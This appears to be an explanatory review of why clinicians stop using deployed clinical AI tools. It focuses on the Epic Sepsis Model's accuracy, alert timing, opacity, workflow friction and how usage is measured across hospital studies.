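# Why Clinicians Stop Using Deployed AI Tools: Missing Explanations or Poor Fit with the Work

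## Why might clinicians stop using an AI tool?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a doctor or nurse a prediction, warning or recommendation about a particular patient. Many newer tools use machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from the records of past patients instead of following one written by an expert. Hospitals that install these tools hope for sustained use, meaning that clinicians still consult the tool and respond to it months or years later. Often the tool is abandoned instead, either because individual clinicians learn to ignore its output or because the organisation switches it off. Researchers disagree about why. Some blame opacity, the user's inability to tell why the tool gave its output. Others blame false alarms, bad timing, interruption, and burdens on people who gain nothing from the tool. The best documented case is warnings about sepsis,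 a deadly complication of infection.

### A warning about a patient already on antibiotics

A doctor in an American emergency department examines a patient, suspects sepsis, records the suspicion in the electronic record and orders laboratory tests and antibiotics. Later, the record software calculates that the patient is at high risk of sepsis and displays a warning on a nurse's screen. Hospital policy requires the nurse to respond. The nurse can select "treatments already initiated" or "notified physician", or silence the warning for 15 or 30 minutes, after which it reappears.

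*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with six clinicians who worked with the Epic Sepsis Model, a prediction tool inside a widely used American record system. All six had come to ignore it. One emergency physician estimated that a department relying strictly on the tool would run three to four hours behind its own doctors. In the clinicians' account, the warning contained nothing new, took up time and gave no reason, and nurses answered it to satisfy a policy. This account is useful because it fits nearly every proposed explanation for why clinicians stop using a tool. However, the researchers recruited the six through acquaintances, so the interviews cannot show how common the experience is.

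Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates of about 49 million patients and 11 million deaths a year worldwide. A blood culture, the standard test, takes at least eight hours, and an untreated patient can die sooner, so doctors must act on incomplete evidence. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend antimicrobial drugs, ideally within one hour of recognition, for septic shock and for probable sepsis without shock. For possible sepsis without shock, they suggest a rapid investigation, with drugs within three hours if the concern persists. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence for these time limits as very low but still treats sepsis as an emergency. A warning therefore helps with diagnosis mainly when it arrives before the clinician suspects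 sepsis.

### From risk score to alert

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the Epic model, which computes a new score for every patient every 15 minutes. The score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means higher risk, but it is not a probability. Each hospital chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms.

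The hospital also decides how the alert reaches people, and can change this without changing the model. An interruptive alert stops the clinician's task until someone answers it, while a passive alert only marks the record. The hospital can also have a nurse watch a list of scores and call the doctor.

Tuttle and colleagues ran the model silently, with no alerts to staff, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. At a threshold of 25 the model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients it flagged, was 62%. Its specificity, the share of other patients it left unflagged, was 87.6%. Applied to 1,000 stays, those rates give roughly the following:

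| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition. Here it is 20 out of 140, or about 14%. The number needed to evaluate is 1 divided by the PPV: staff must check about seven flagged patients to find one with sepsis. In general,

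PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Low prevalence is a major reason that many of a tool's alerts are false. When few patients have the condition, even a small error rate among the many who don't can produce more false alerts than true ones. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a score with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity for an event with 2% prevalence. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is about 66%, and lowering the specificity to 96% cuts the PPV in half.

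Developers more often quote the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Boston model's AUROC of 0.86 sounds far better than its PPV of 14%, though both were measured on the same patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) also reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 and PPVs of 13% to 26% at four American health systems. The AUROC ignores prevalence and averages over thresholds that no hospital would choose. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two sample scores. One has an AUROC of 0.93 and, at a usable threshold, catches 85% of cases and produces 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, of which one in nine is true. The other has an AUROC of 0.88 and catches 70% of cases, but it produces only six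 alerts, of which one in three is true. Ward staff could reasonably prefer the second.

A tool with a low PPV can still be worth using. Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that several fruitless checks can be acceptable if they lead to one early detection of a deadly condition and each check is brief. The time each check takes depends partly on what the alert displays.

### Three kinds of opacity

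Writers on medical AI use "opacity" for several obstacles to understanding a tool. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* lists trade secrecy, lay users' ignorance of programming, and the complexity of the algorithm. For a clinician facing an alert, a more useful distinction is between complexity, secrecy, and the lack of a reason on the screen, because different people can fix each one.

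Some models are so complex that even experts who inspect them cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) adopts the term "inference opacity" for this problem. Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system at Duke University Hospital, has it. Duke's own staff built the system, so the opacity is not due to a vendor's secrecy. The remedy is a simpler model or an explanation computed afterwards, such as a feature attribution, which gives each input (heart rate, say) a share of the prediction.

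Clinicians may be unable to understand even a simple model if its developer keeps it secret. The first version of the Epic model was proprietary, but it was a penalised logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of a patient's measurements, which a doctor could in principle have followed. Regulators can fix this problem by requiring disclosure. As of January 2026, American developers of certified health record software had to supply detailed information about the predictive tools they included, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The federal office in charge, ASTP/ONC, has proposed dropping these "model card" requirements altogether in its rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. A model card can help a hospital decide whether to buy or keep a tool, but it doesn't help a nurse who has a warning on the screen.

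That nurse needs a reason at the bedside, and whether the tool provides one there depends on its interface design. Zhang and colleagues found that the Epic software did list the percentage each factor contributed to the score, but so deep in the interface that only one of the six clinicians knew about it.

An alert can also be free of all three kinds and still fail. The sepsis alert at Penn State's Hershey Medical Center followed published rules and displayed the criteria that had triggered it. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026) surveyed the hospital's junior doctors in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, and 62 of the 80 who knew the alert called it unhelpful. Only 13.7% of those invited replied, and doctors who disliked the alert may have been more likely to reply. Even so, displaying the criteria was not enough to convince these doctors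 that the alert was helpful.

### Rival causes and their predictions

If opacity were the main cause of abandonment, clinicians would use an alert more when a hospital added reasons to it and changed nothing else. One physician in the study by Zhang and colleagues expected this, saying that a more accurate model would not help because doctors were already unsure how the current one worked. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite view from 20 users of TREWS, another machine learning system for sepsis. None fully understood the model, and they did not think knowing its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. These are all clinicians' predictions about their own behaviour, so testing whether reasons increase use would require comparing what clinicians do when given the same alert with and without them.

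If inaccuracy were the reason, use would rise and fall with the PPV. Clinicians would respond more often to a retrained model with fewer false alarms, even if its alerts appeared in the same pop-up and still came without reasons. They would also respond less as false alarms accumulated, a pattern they call alert fatigue. Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024), in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, interviewed ten users of the Epic tool in Chicago. All five who encountered its alerts once a day or less viewed it favourably, compared with one of the five who encountered them more often. The sample is tiny, and frequent alerts interrupt as well as mislead, so the difference does not show that inaccuracy was the cause.

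If the problem is instead that alerts are badly timed or tell clinicians nothing new, clinicians would dismiss correct alerts too. An alert like the one in the opening case can still count as correct in the PPV, depending on how researchers calculate it. In their main analysis, Wong and colleagues credited alerts that came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, even if a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. They separately compared the timing of alerts with that of doctors' first orders. If timing or lack of new information is the problem, dismissals would cluster on patients already being treated, and a hospital that suppressed those alerts would see better responses to the rest. Among the Penn State doctors who found the tools unhelpful, 68.7% complained of alerts on patients already under treatment, nearly as many as the 74.6% who complained of alerts on patients without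 sepsis. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that intensive care alerts at Mott Children's Hospital also often fired after bedside staff had identified severe sepsis.

Alerts can also come too early. The TREWS developers delayed theirs until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, because doctors wanted something they could verify. An alert is useful after there is evidence to check but before the doctor has reached the same conclusion, and in an emergency department that interval may be short. Even a well-timed score may add little if it doesn't indicate a next step. Most of the clinicians Zhang and colleagues interviewed did not know what to do about a high or low score.

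Workflow friction is the time, interruption and extra steps that a tool adds to clinical work. If it were the main reason clinicians stop using a tool, use would rise when a hospital kept the same model but changed how it delivered alerts, for example by replacing a pop-up with a passive mark or sending the alert to someone else. Duke sent its scores to rapid response nurses from the start, because its clinical team judged that earlier alerts had left frontline staff too fatigued, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. The nurses review charts remotely and telephone the emergency doctors. If friction were the main reason, clinicians would also dismiss more alerts when they were busier. Users in Chicago put other tasks ahead of the alerts when patient numbers were high. At Penn State, half of the dissatisfied doctors objected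 to an alert that appeared whenever they opened a chart.

The last possible explanation is incentives. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed both the recipients of alerts at a Boston hospital and the people who approve and maintain them. The second group feared a missed case, or a citation from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, more than they feared excess alerts. One information systems employee thought an alert that users accepted 20% of the time was doing really well. Medicare, the federal insurance programme, adds pressure by tying payment to a measure of sepsis care known as SEP-1. If incentives are the main cause, use should change with payment, liability or paid staff time, even when the tool and its delivery stay the same. The two forms of abandonment should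 also occur separately, with clinicians ignoring an alert for years while the hospital keeps it running, because the people who can switch it off do not bear its burden.

### Opacity costs time

Clinicians tend to give several reasons at once, so asking them which matters most does not give a clear answer. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, found false alarms, alert fatigue, low precision and a lack of transparency among the stated reasons for poor acceptance. The causes also affect one another. Raising the alert threshold, for instance, usually improves the positive predictive value and reduces interruptions, but it may delay the remaining alerts.

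Opacity and friction are the hardest pair to separate, because an unexplained alert takes longer to check. A doctor who knows that falling blood pressure drove the score can check the blood pressure, but one who knows only that the score is high must go through the chart. One of the doctors Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed routinely did so before responding. Missing explanations also slowed conversations between doctors and nurses. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with doctors and nurses at Duke, where emergency doctors sometimes asked the nurse on the telephone why a patient who did not look septic had a high score. The nurse could see the colour of the patient's card on the screen but did not know the reason for the score either.

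Some Duke nurses were so uneasy about calling doctors with little information that they waited for more results to reach the record. Calls could therefore come late even when the score was early, and a doctor who complained about the timing may have been complaining indirectly about the missing explanation. Missing explanations can also make false alarms harder to dismiss. One Duke physician had noticed that ordering blood cultures seemed to bring a call from the Sepsis Watch nurse an hour later. If the nurse had given the order as the reason for the call, the doctor could have discounted the call in seconds.

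Explanations take time to read. TREWS offered measures of feature importance, but its users seldom had time to explore them. One doctor interviewed by Zhang and colleagues complained that the Epic record already held too much information and required too many clicks.

If a trial found that clinicians used a tool more when its alerts came with explanations, there would be two possible reasons. Clinicians may have trusted the tool more because they understood it better, or the explanations may only have reduced the time needed to check each alert. To distinguish these, researchers would have to time the response to each alert and compare the explanations with something else that saves time but doesn't explain the model, such as a display of the latest laboratory results. A trial that found no effect would also be ambiguous if reading the explanation took as long as the checking it replaced.

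## How often do deployed AI tools go unused?

Most evidence of low use comes from older decision support tools that follow fixed rules. There is much less evidence for AI tools. Many hospitals report having them, but few studies count how often clinicians consult them, and even fewer keep counting after the first year. Some published figures count the hospitals that own a tool, while others count the clinicians who have ever tried it or the alerts that anyone answered.

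### Where use can fail

Before an AI tool can affect a patient's care, the hospital must install it and its output must reach a clinician. The clinician then has to open the output, judge it, agree with it, act on it and keep doing so. The likely causes of failure differ from stage to stage.

| Stage | A loss here may reflect | It cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital installs the tool | Cost, or what the record system's vendor offers | What clinicians think of the tool |
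| The output reaches a clinician | Poor routing, or a display that is easy to miss | Whether the clinician would have used it |
| The clinician opens it | Workload, interruption or earlier false alarms | Whether this particular output was right |
| The clinician judges it | Too little time or information to check it | What the clinician thought, if the only trace is a click |
| The clinician agrees | False alarms or a missing explanation | Whether the disagreement was a mistake |
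| The clinician acts | Treatment already under way, or no clear next step | Whether the output was correct |
| The clinician keeps using it | Alert fatigue, or having learned what the tool teaches | Whether patients are worse off |

Record systems log clicks, so researchers can count the alerts that clinicians opened or answered but have to infer the clinicians' judgement. If a nurse selects "notified physician" only to satisfy a policy, the log still records a response. A doctor who reads a passive score without clicking anything may leave no record.

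*The Impact of Automated Electronic Surveillance of Electronic Medical Records* reports that the attending physicians of children in hospital received 244 automated alerts over five months in 2015 and 2016, and that 29 of these (12%) led to an intervention. Alerts about infections from central lines and urinary catheters led to an intervention 24.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for alerts about newborn sepsis and general deterioration. Readers cannot tell from these counts how many of the other 215 alerts were false, late or wrongly disregarded.

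### Hospitals that have AI

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2025 technology survey. They estimate that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI and that 70% used it to predict risks for inpatients, the category that includes sepsis models. The person who knew most about information technology at each hospital was meant to answer the survey. A hospital would therefore count as a user even if its nurses ignored every sepsis alert.

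The fact that a hospital has a tool may also be weak evidence that its doctors wanted it. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the developer of their record system. Hospitals with Epic records were 21 percentage points more likely to have predictive AI than hospitals with other systems, after adjustment for size, resources and other characteristics.

The survey is also a poor measure of abandonment. Richwine and colleagues grouped together all hospitals without AI, whether they planned to adopt it, had no plans or did not know, so a hospital that had dropped its only tool would look the same as one that had never had any. The share of hospitals reporting predictive AI integrated with their records was 71% in 2024 and 57% in 2025, but the difference may not reflect withdrawal. Richwine and colleagues do not report a decline, and the two surveys may have asked the question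 differently. For *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, hospitals also reported how much of their predictive AI they monitored after implementation, but monitoring does not show whether staff use the tools.

The most common use of AI in 2025 was ambient documentation, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. It was in use at 73% of hospitals and helped raise the share of hospitals with generative AI from 32% to 77% in a year. A doctor who reports using AI may well mean this kind of software, and may still dismiss every sepsis warning.

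### Where the figure of 6 to 45% comes from

In their paper on TREWS, Henry and colleagues write that most systems either need dedicated staff or have users who respond to only 6–45% of alerts. They cite three publications, but two are studies of rule-based calculators and the third did not measure responses to alerts.

Khan, Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Provider Adoption With Adaptive Clinical Decision Support Surveillance*, studied a calculator for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) that appeared when emergency doctors at two hospitals ordered certain tests. At first, doctors completed it 6.5% of the time at one hospital and 14.7% at the other. After the team changed when the calculator appeared and which tests it allowed, the rates rose to 29.3% and 42.6%.

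Mann, Hess and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive design of a clinical decision support tool*, studied a calculator meant to reduce unnecessary antibiotics for sore throats and coughs. In an earlier trial at one teaching clinic, clinicians had completed it in 68% of cases. When the researchers adapted it for 33 clinics in two health systems, the completion rates after six months were 17% in the first system and 5% in the second. The prompt in the second system was easy to overlook, so part of the drop there may have come from clinicians who never noticed it.

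The upper limit of 45% seems to come from *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020), which pooled 122 trials and measured the share of patients who received the care that a tool recommended. In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received that care without the tool. Decision support added 5.8 percentage points, for a total of about 45%. Most of those patients would have received the care anyway, so the range of 6–45% is not an estimate of how often clinicians respond to AI alerts.

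A sounder figure exists for older tools. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, pooled 55 controlled studies of tools that clinicians were free to ignore. On average, clinicians used them in 34.2% of the possible cases (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%). Results varied so widely between studies that the average is a poor predictor of how often clinicians will use any one tool.

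Kouri and colleagues also examined whether any of 52 features were associated with higher use. Whether a tool presented its reasoning or evidence did not predict use, nor did whether it made clear why it had appeared. Use was higher where developers had formally checked the patient data that the tool needed, and where they had dealt with other obstacles to the recommended care, such as the cost of a drug. The analysis was exploratory and compared different tools in different places, so it is only weak evidence against opacity as a cause of low use.

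The source cited for one recent figure on an AI tool does not support it. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, writes that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic sepsis alerts in 2023, citing *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024). That paper compares six scores for general deterioration at the Yale New Haven hospitals. It does not include the Epic Sepsis Model or report an acknowledgement rate.

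The 13% figure probably comes from AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024), which summarises a talk by a Yale New Haven nurse practitioner. AgileMD sells eCART, the score that came out best in the comparison, and Edelson co-founded the company. The recap does not explain what counted as acknowledging an alert or who received the alerts, so the figure cannot be used to measure how often clinicians respond.

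### Counting clinicians and counting alerts

Measured use can depend more on what a study counts than on which tool it examines. In the review by Kouri and colleagues, average use was 65.6% in studies that counted clinicians, 32.9% in those that counted patients or visits, and 26.1% in those that counted events such as alerts. A clinician counted as a user after using the tool once during the study. Suppose ten doctors each receive 100 alerts, and six of them open one alert each and then give up. Sixty per cent of the doctors have used the tool, but they have opened only 0.6% of the alerts. A survey of whether doctors use AI is similar to counting the doctors, and an alert log is similar to counting the alerts.

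Alert logs can also overstate how often clinicians ignore alerts. In the children's intensive care unit described in *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, an alert kept returning until the nurse completed a second screening form exactly as the software required, so one unfinished form could add several alerts to the total. Routine respiratory therapy set off about 15% of the sepsis alerts, and nurses would have had good reason to ignore those.

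Surveys and scan counts can classify occasional use differently. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* tracked the introduction of an AI tool at a large public hospital, where many clinicians came to use it as an occasional second check on their own reading. They would count as users in a yes-or-no survey, but a count of scans might suggest that they had largely abandoned the tool. The study recommends combining usage logs with observation of the work, which would help distinguish deliberate selective use from neglect.

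### When dismissing an alert is correct

A clinician who checked every alert from the Boston sepsis model, which has a PPV of about 14%, and judged each one correctly would accept about 14% of them. A log that counted only accepted alerts would show about 14% use, even though the clinician had consulted the tool every time. An acceptance rate therefore means little without the tool's PPV.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* shows how hard it can be to judge whether a doctor was right to dismiss an alert. It examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and in about 31% of those the patient had sepsis at some point. When only sepsis within a six-hour window was counted, the positive predictive value was 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes. A doctor who dismissed an alert because sepsis was not imminent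 would usually have been right. A doctor who had already recognised the sepsis could also dismiss a true alert without harming the patient.

A response rate alone cannot show whether clinicians dismissed alerts because of sound judgement or alert fatigue. To identify mistaken dismissals, researchers would have to link each response to the patient's later diagnosis and to what the clinician had already ordered.

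### Use after the first year

The studies in the review by Kouri and colleagues lasted 10.3 months on average, too short to show whether clinicians kept using the tools for several years. Mann and colleagues followed the use of their calculator for twelve months. Completion fell from 17% to 14% in one health system and from 5% to 4% in the other, so most of the shortfall against the earlier trial had appeared by the sixth month. In group interviews, some clinicians said they had learned the criteria and no longer needed the calculator. If they still applied those criteria, the tool had succeeded with them even though they no longer used it.

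*Sustainability of a Clinical Decision Support Intervention for Outpatient Care* (Vinson, Casey and colleagues, 2022) is a rare longer follow-up. It covers 21 emergency departments four years after physicians at some of them had promoted a decision support tool for pulmonary embolism. The departments where physicians had promoted the tool still managed low-risk patients better than the former control departments. Here too, the result doesn't show whether doctors were still using the tool, since they may have kept up the better care without opening it.

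Even for a single tool, reports of use at different times can be hard to compare. *Nudging Health Care Providers' Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* describes what appears to be the calculator that Khan and colleagues had improved, and reports that only 15% of clinicians used it, well below the completion rates of 29.3% and 42.6% in the earlier paper. Use may have fallen after the earlier study ended, or the later paper may have measured the share of clinicians who used the tool, while the earlier one measured the share of occasions on which it was completed.

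For AI tools, long-term evidence is scarcer still. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* combined 44 studies of what clinicians and others thought about diagnostic AI, and found no data on how such tools become embedded or change over time. In *Barriers to and Facilitators of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Health Care*, Hassan, Kushniruk and Borycki (2024) distinguish implementation, the introduction of a tool, from adoption, its acceptance into everyday practice, and found that a number of studies reported only on implementation. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* covers a four-year project, but reports that the framework used to evaluate it captured changes over time poorly. TREWS is an exception, with two years of data from five hospitals, in which evaluations were entered for 89% of its alerts.

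Hospitals have switched tools off for various reasons. Khan and colleagues cite an emergency department that removed a pulmonary embolism calculator because its doctors resisted it, although the share of scans that found a clot had risen from 9% to 12%. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many. The hospital that Henry and colleagues studied turned off its rule-based sepsis alert because TREWS had replaced it. Nobody can calculate a rate of discontinuation from these cases without a count of all the tools that hospitals have installed.

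Published studies probably overstate use. Of the 443 studies that otherwise qualified for Kouri and colleagues' review, only 55 (12.4%) reported how often clinicians used the tool, and the tool's developers co-wrote 48 of those. The reviewers suspect that true use is lower than their average because researchers are more likely to report favourable figures. Hospitals also have little reason to publish papers about disappointing products they have switched off, while companies benefit from publicising successes. For example, the AgileMD recap that gives 13% for Epic's sepsis alerts also reports that Yale nurses completed a sepsis screen or recorded their level of worry for more than 90% of the patients flagged by AgileMD's own product.

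## Do false alarms explain why clinicians ignore the most widely deployed sepsis model?

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best case for testing whether false alarms lead clinicians to ignore an AI tool, because researchers have measured its accuracy at many hospitals and Epic has since replaced the original with a more accurate version. Most patients flagged by either version never develop sepsis. Researchers know much less about how clinicians respond to those flags.

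### A simple model with a secret formula

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum that a doctor could have followed if Epic had not kept the formula secret. The penalty shrinks the weights so that accidental patterns in the training records have less influence.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that independent researchers objected to this secrecy, and that Epic replied that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. Both statements could be true, since a hospital's analysts may receive documents that outside researchers don't.

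How Epic trained the model probably affected its accuracy more than the secrecy did. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic used more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems. It identified sepsis from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Antibiotics were also among its inputs, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score meant to warn them.

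### The 2021 Michigan study

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, who later led the study of the second version, published an independent test of the first version of Epic's model with colleagues at the University of Michigan. It covered 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, of which 7% involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, below the minimum of 0.76 stated in Epic's information sheet. At a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) also lists a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12%.

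Sources give the study's number needed to evaluate as 8, 15 or 109. The figure of 8 comes from the study's counts. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 843 of which involved sepsis, so staff who checked each flagged patient once would find one case for about every eight checks. The figure of 109 applies if staff check a patient every time the score exceeds 6 and count only sepsis that begins within the next four hours. It is higher because repeated checks add to the work and the short window excludes most of the sepsis cases the model flagged.

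The figure of 15 appears to be an error. Patient Safety Solutions and Healthcare Innovation both give it as the number of patients to evaluate to find one with sepsis, if each patient triggers only one alert and sepsis at any later point counts. The first figure is for the same quantity, which works out to eight from the study's counts.

Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received timely antibiotics, a figure more relevant to the alert's usefulness than the other three. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whose treatment was late. Epic cited the same 183 patients in the model's defence, telling Jercich that the model would probably have identified them when they might otherwise have been missed.

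Epic also objected to the threshold, arguing that a score of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to assess many patients, and that doctors and ward nurses should have a higher threshold with fewer false alarms. An Epic report quoted by the journalist Aquino gives a PPV of 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. But a higher threshold may delay alerts. EHRIntelligence describes a study that tested thresholds of 8 to 10. The model was more specific at those thresholds but missed more cases, and clinicians had typically acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold.

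Epic also defended the model by citing a result from Prisma Health in South Carolina, where the company said the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023) later published what appears to be that study, with a PPV of 33.8%, nearly three times Michigan's. Part of the gap arises because sepsis was more common at Prisma. By diagnosis codes, 10.2% of the Prisma patients had it, and at that prevalence Michigan's sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of about 18%. The choice of definition may explain some of the rest, since Epic had trained the model on billing codes. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, disagreed with Epic over whether billing codes identify the patients and the moments that matter to a hospital,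 but did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

### Correct alerts that came late

A model that uses doctors' orders as inputs can appear accurate simply because the doctors' judgment is accurate. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how far this was true of the first Epic model. They calculated its accuracy in three ways across 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The first calculation used every score until discharge, and the second used only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The third also excluded scores that came after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since any of these orders suggests that someone already suspected sepsis.

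| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those also before the first sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model performed no better than chance when a warning would have been most useful. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, a clinician had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. As one would expect from these figures, one hospital clinician interviewed by Khan and Schnipper could not recall a new case they had caught because of the sepsis flag.

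Dependence on doctors' orders does not explain all of the decline. Any prediction is harder early in a stay, when the record holds fewer measurements. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without information about current orders. Its AUROC also fell between the second and third calculations, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, so its reliance on clinicians' behaviour probably added to the difficulty any model would face.

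These results suggest that false alarms may not explain why clinicians ignored the first version. They may have ignored it because most of its alerts were wrong, or because the correct ones tended to arrive after clinicians had begun to act. An overall dismissal rate could not distinguish between these reasons.

### The pause at Michigan

The clearest case of a hospital switching off the model's alerts is Michigan's pause in April 2020. Nurses' complaints prompted the pause, which came three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient.

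*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* tested whether alert volume had risen. The researchers, including Singh, applied a threshold of 6 to scores from four health systems and counted at most one alert per patient per day. They compared the calendar week three weeks before each system's first Covid-19 case with the week three weeks after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery. Daily alerts still rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and was 23% two weeks later.

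The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, but the researchers did not measure accuracy, so they could not tell whether the additional alerts were false. The patients who remained in hospital were sicker, and many more of them may have been deteriorating. Even a correct alert could have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis and these patients had a viral disease. In University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh says the study "does not quantify alert fatigue".

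The pause is therefore good evidence that too many alerts can end a tool's use, at least temporarily. It is weaker evidence that false alarms can do so, and it is no evidence that opacity was the cause, since the model was no more opaque in April than in February.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that replaced the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by earlier ones. Tuttle and colleagues count 66 features, drawn from 900 candidate variables. No doctor could follow the calculation by hand, so secrecy is no longer the only obstacle to understanding the model. Epic also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ dysfunction. Hospitals could now adjust the model to their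 own past patients, which was sensible because the first version's accuracy had varied between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes that variation across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters.

By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues tested both on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, and the new version was better at every site and at every threshold. Its AUROCs were 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

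The new version also depended less on what doctors had already noticed. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among correctly flagged patients, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the site. Clinicians could therefore have learned something new from many of the correct alerts.

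The stated sensitivity excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had not had a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. The researchers left them out because the new version cannot score patients reliably in that hour without the test. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, the model detected about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%.

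A pooled estimate looks much worse. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined independent tests of several Epic tools. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the review's AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65, below the range that Epic had reported. Epic responded that most of the 22 studies concerned its first-generation models. The review searched for studies only up to August 2025, before the four-system results appeared, so its estimate is weak evidence about the current version. However, PPVs are still low in the most favourable recent data.

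### Why a better model still raises many false alarms

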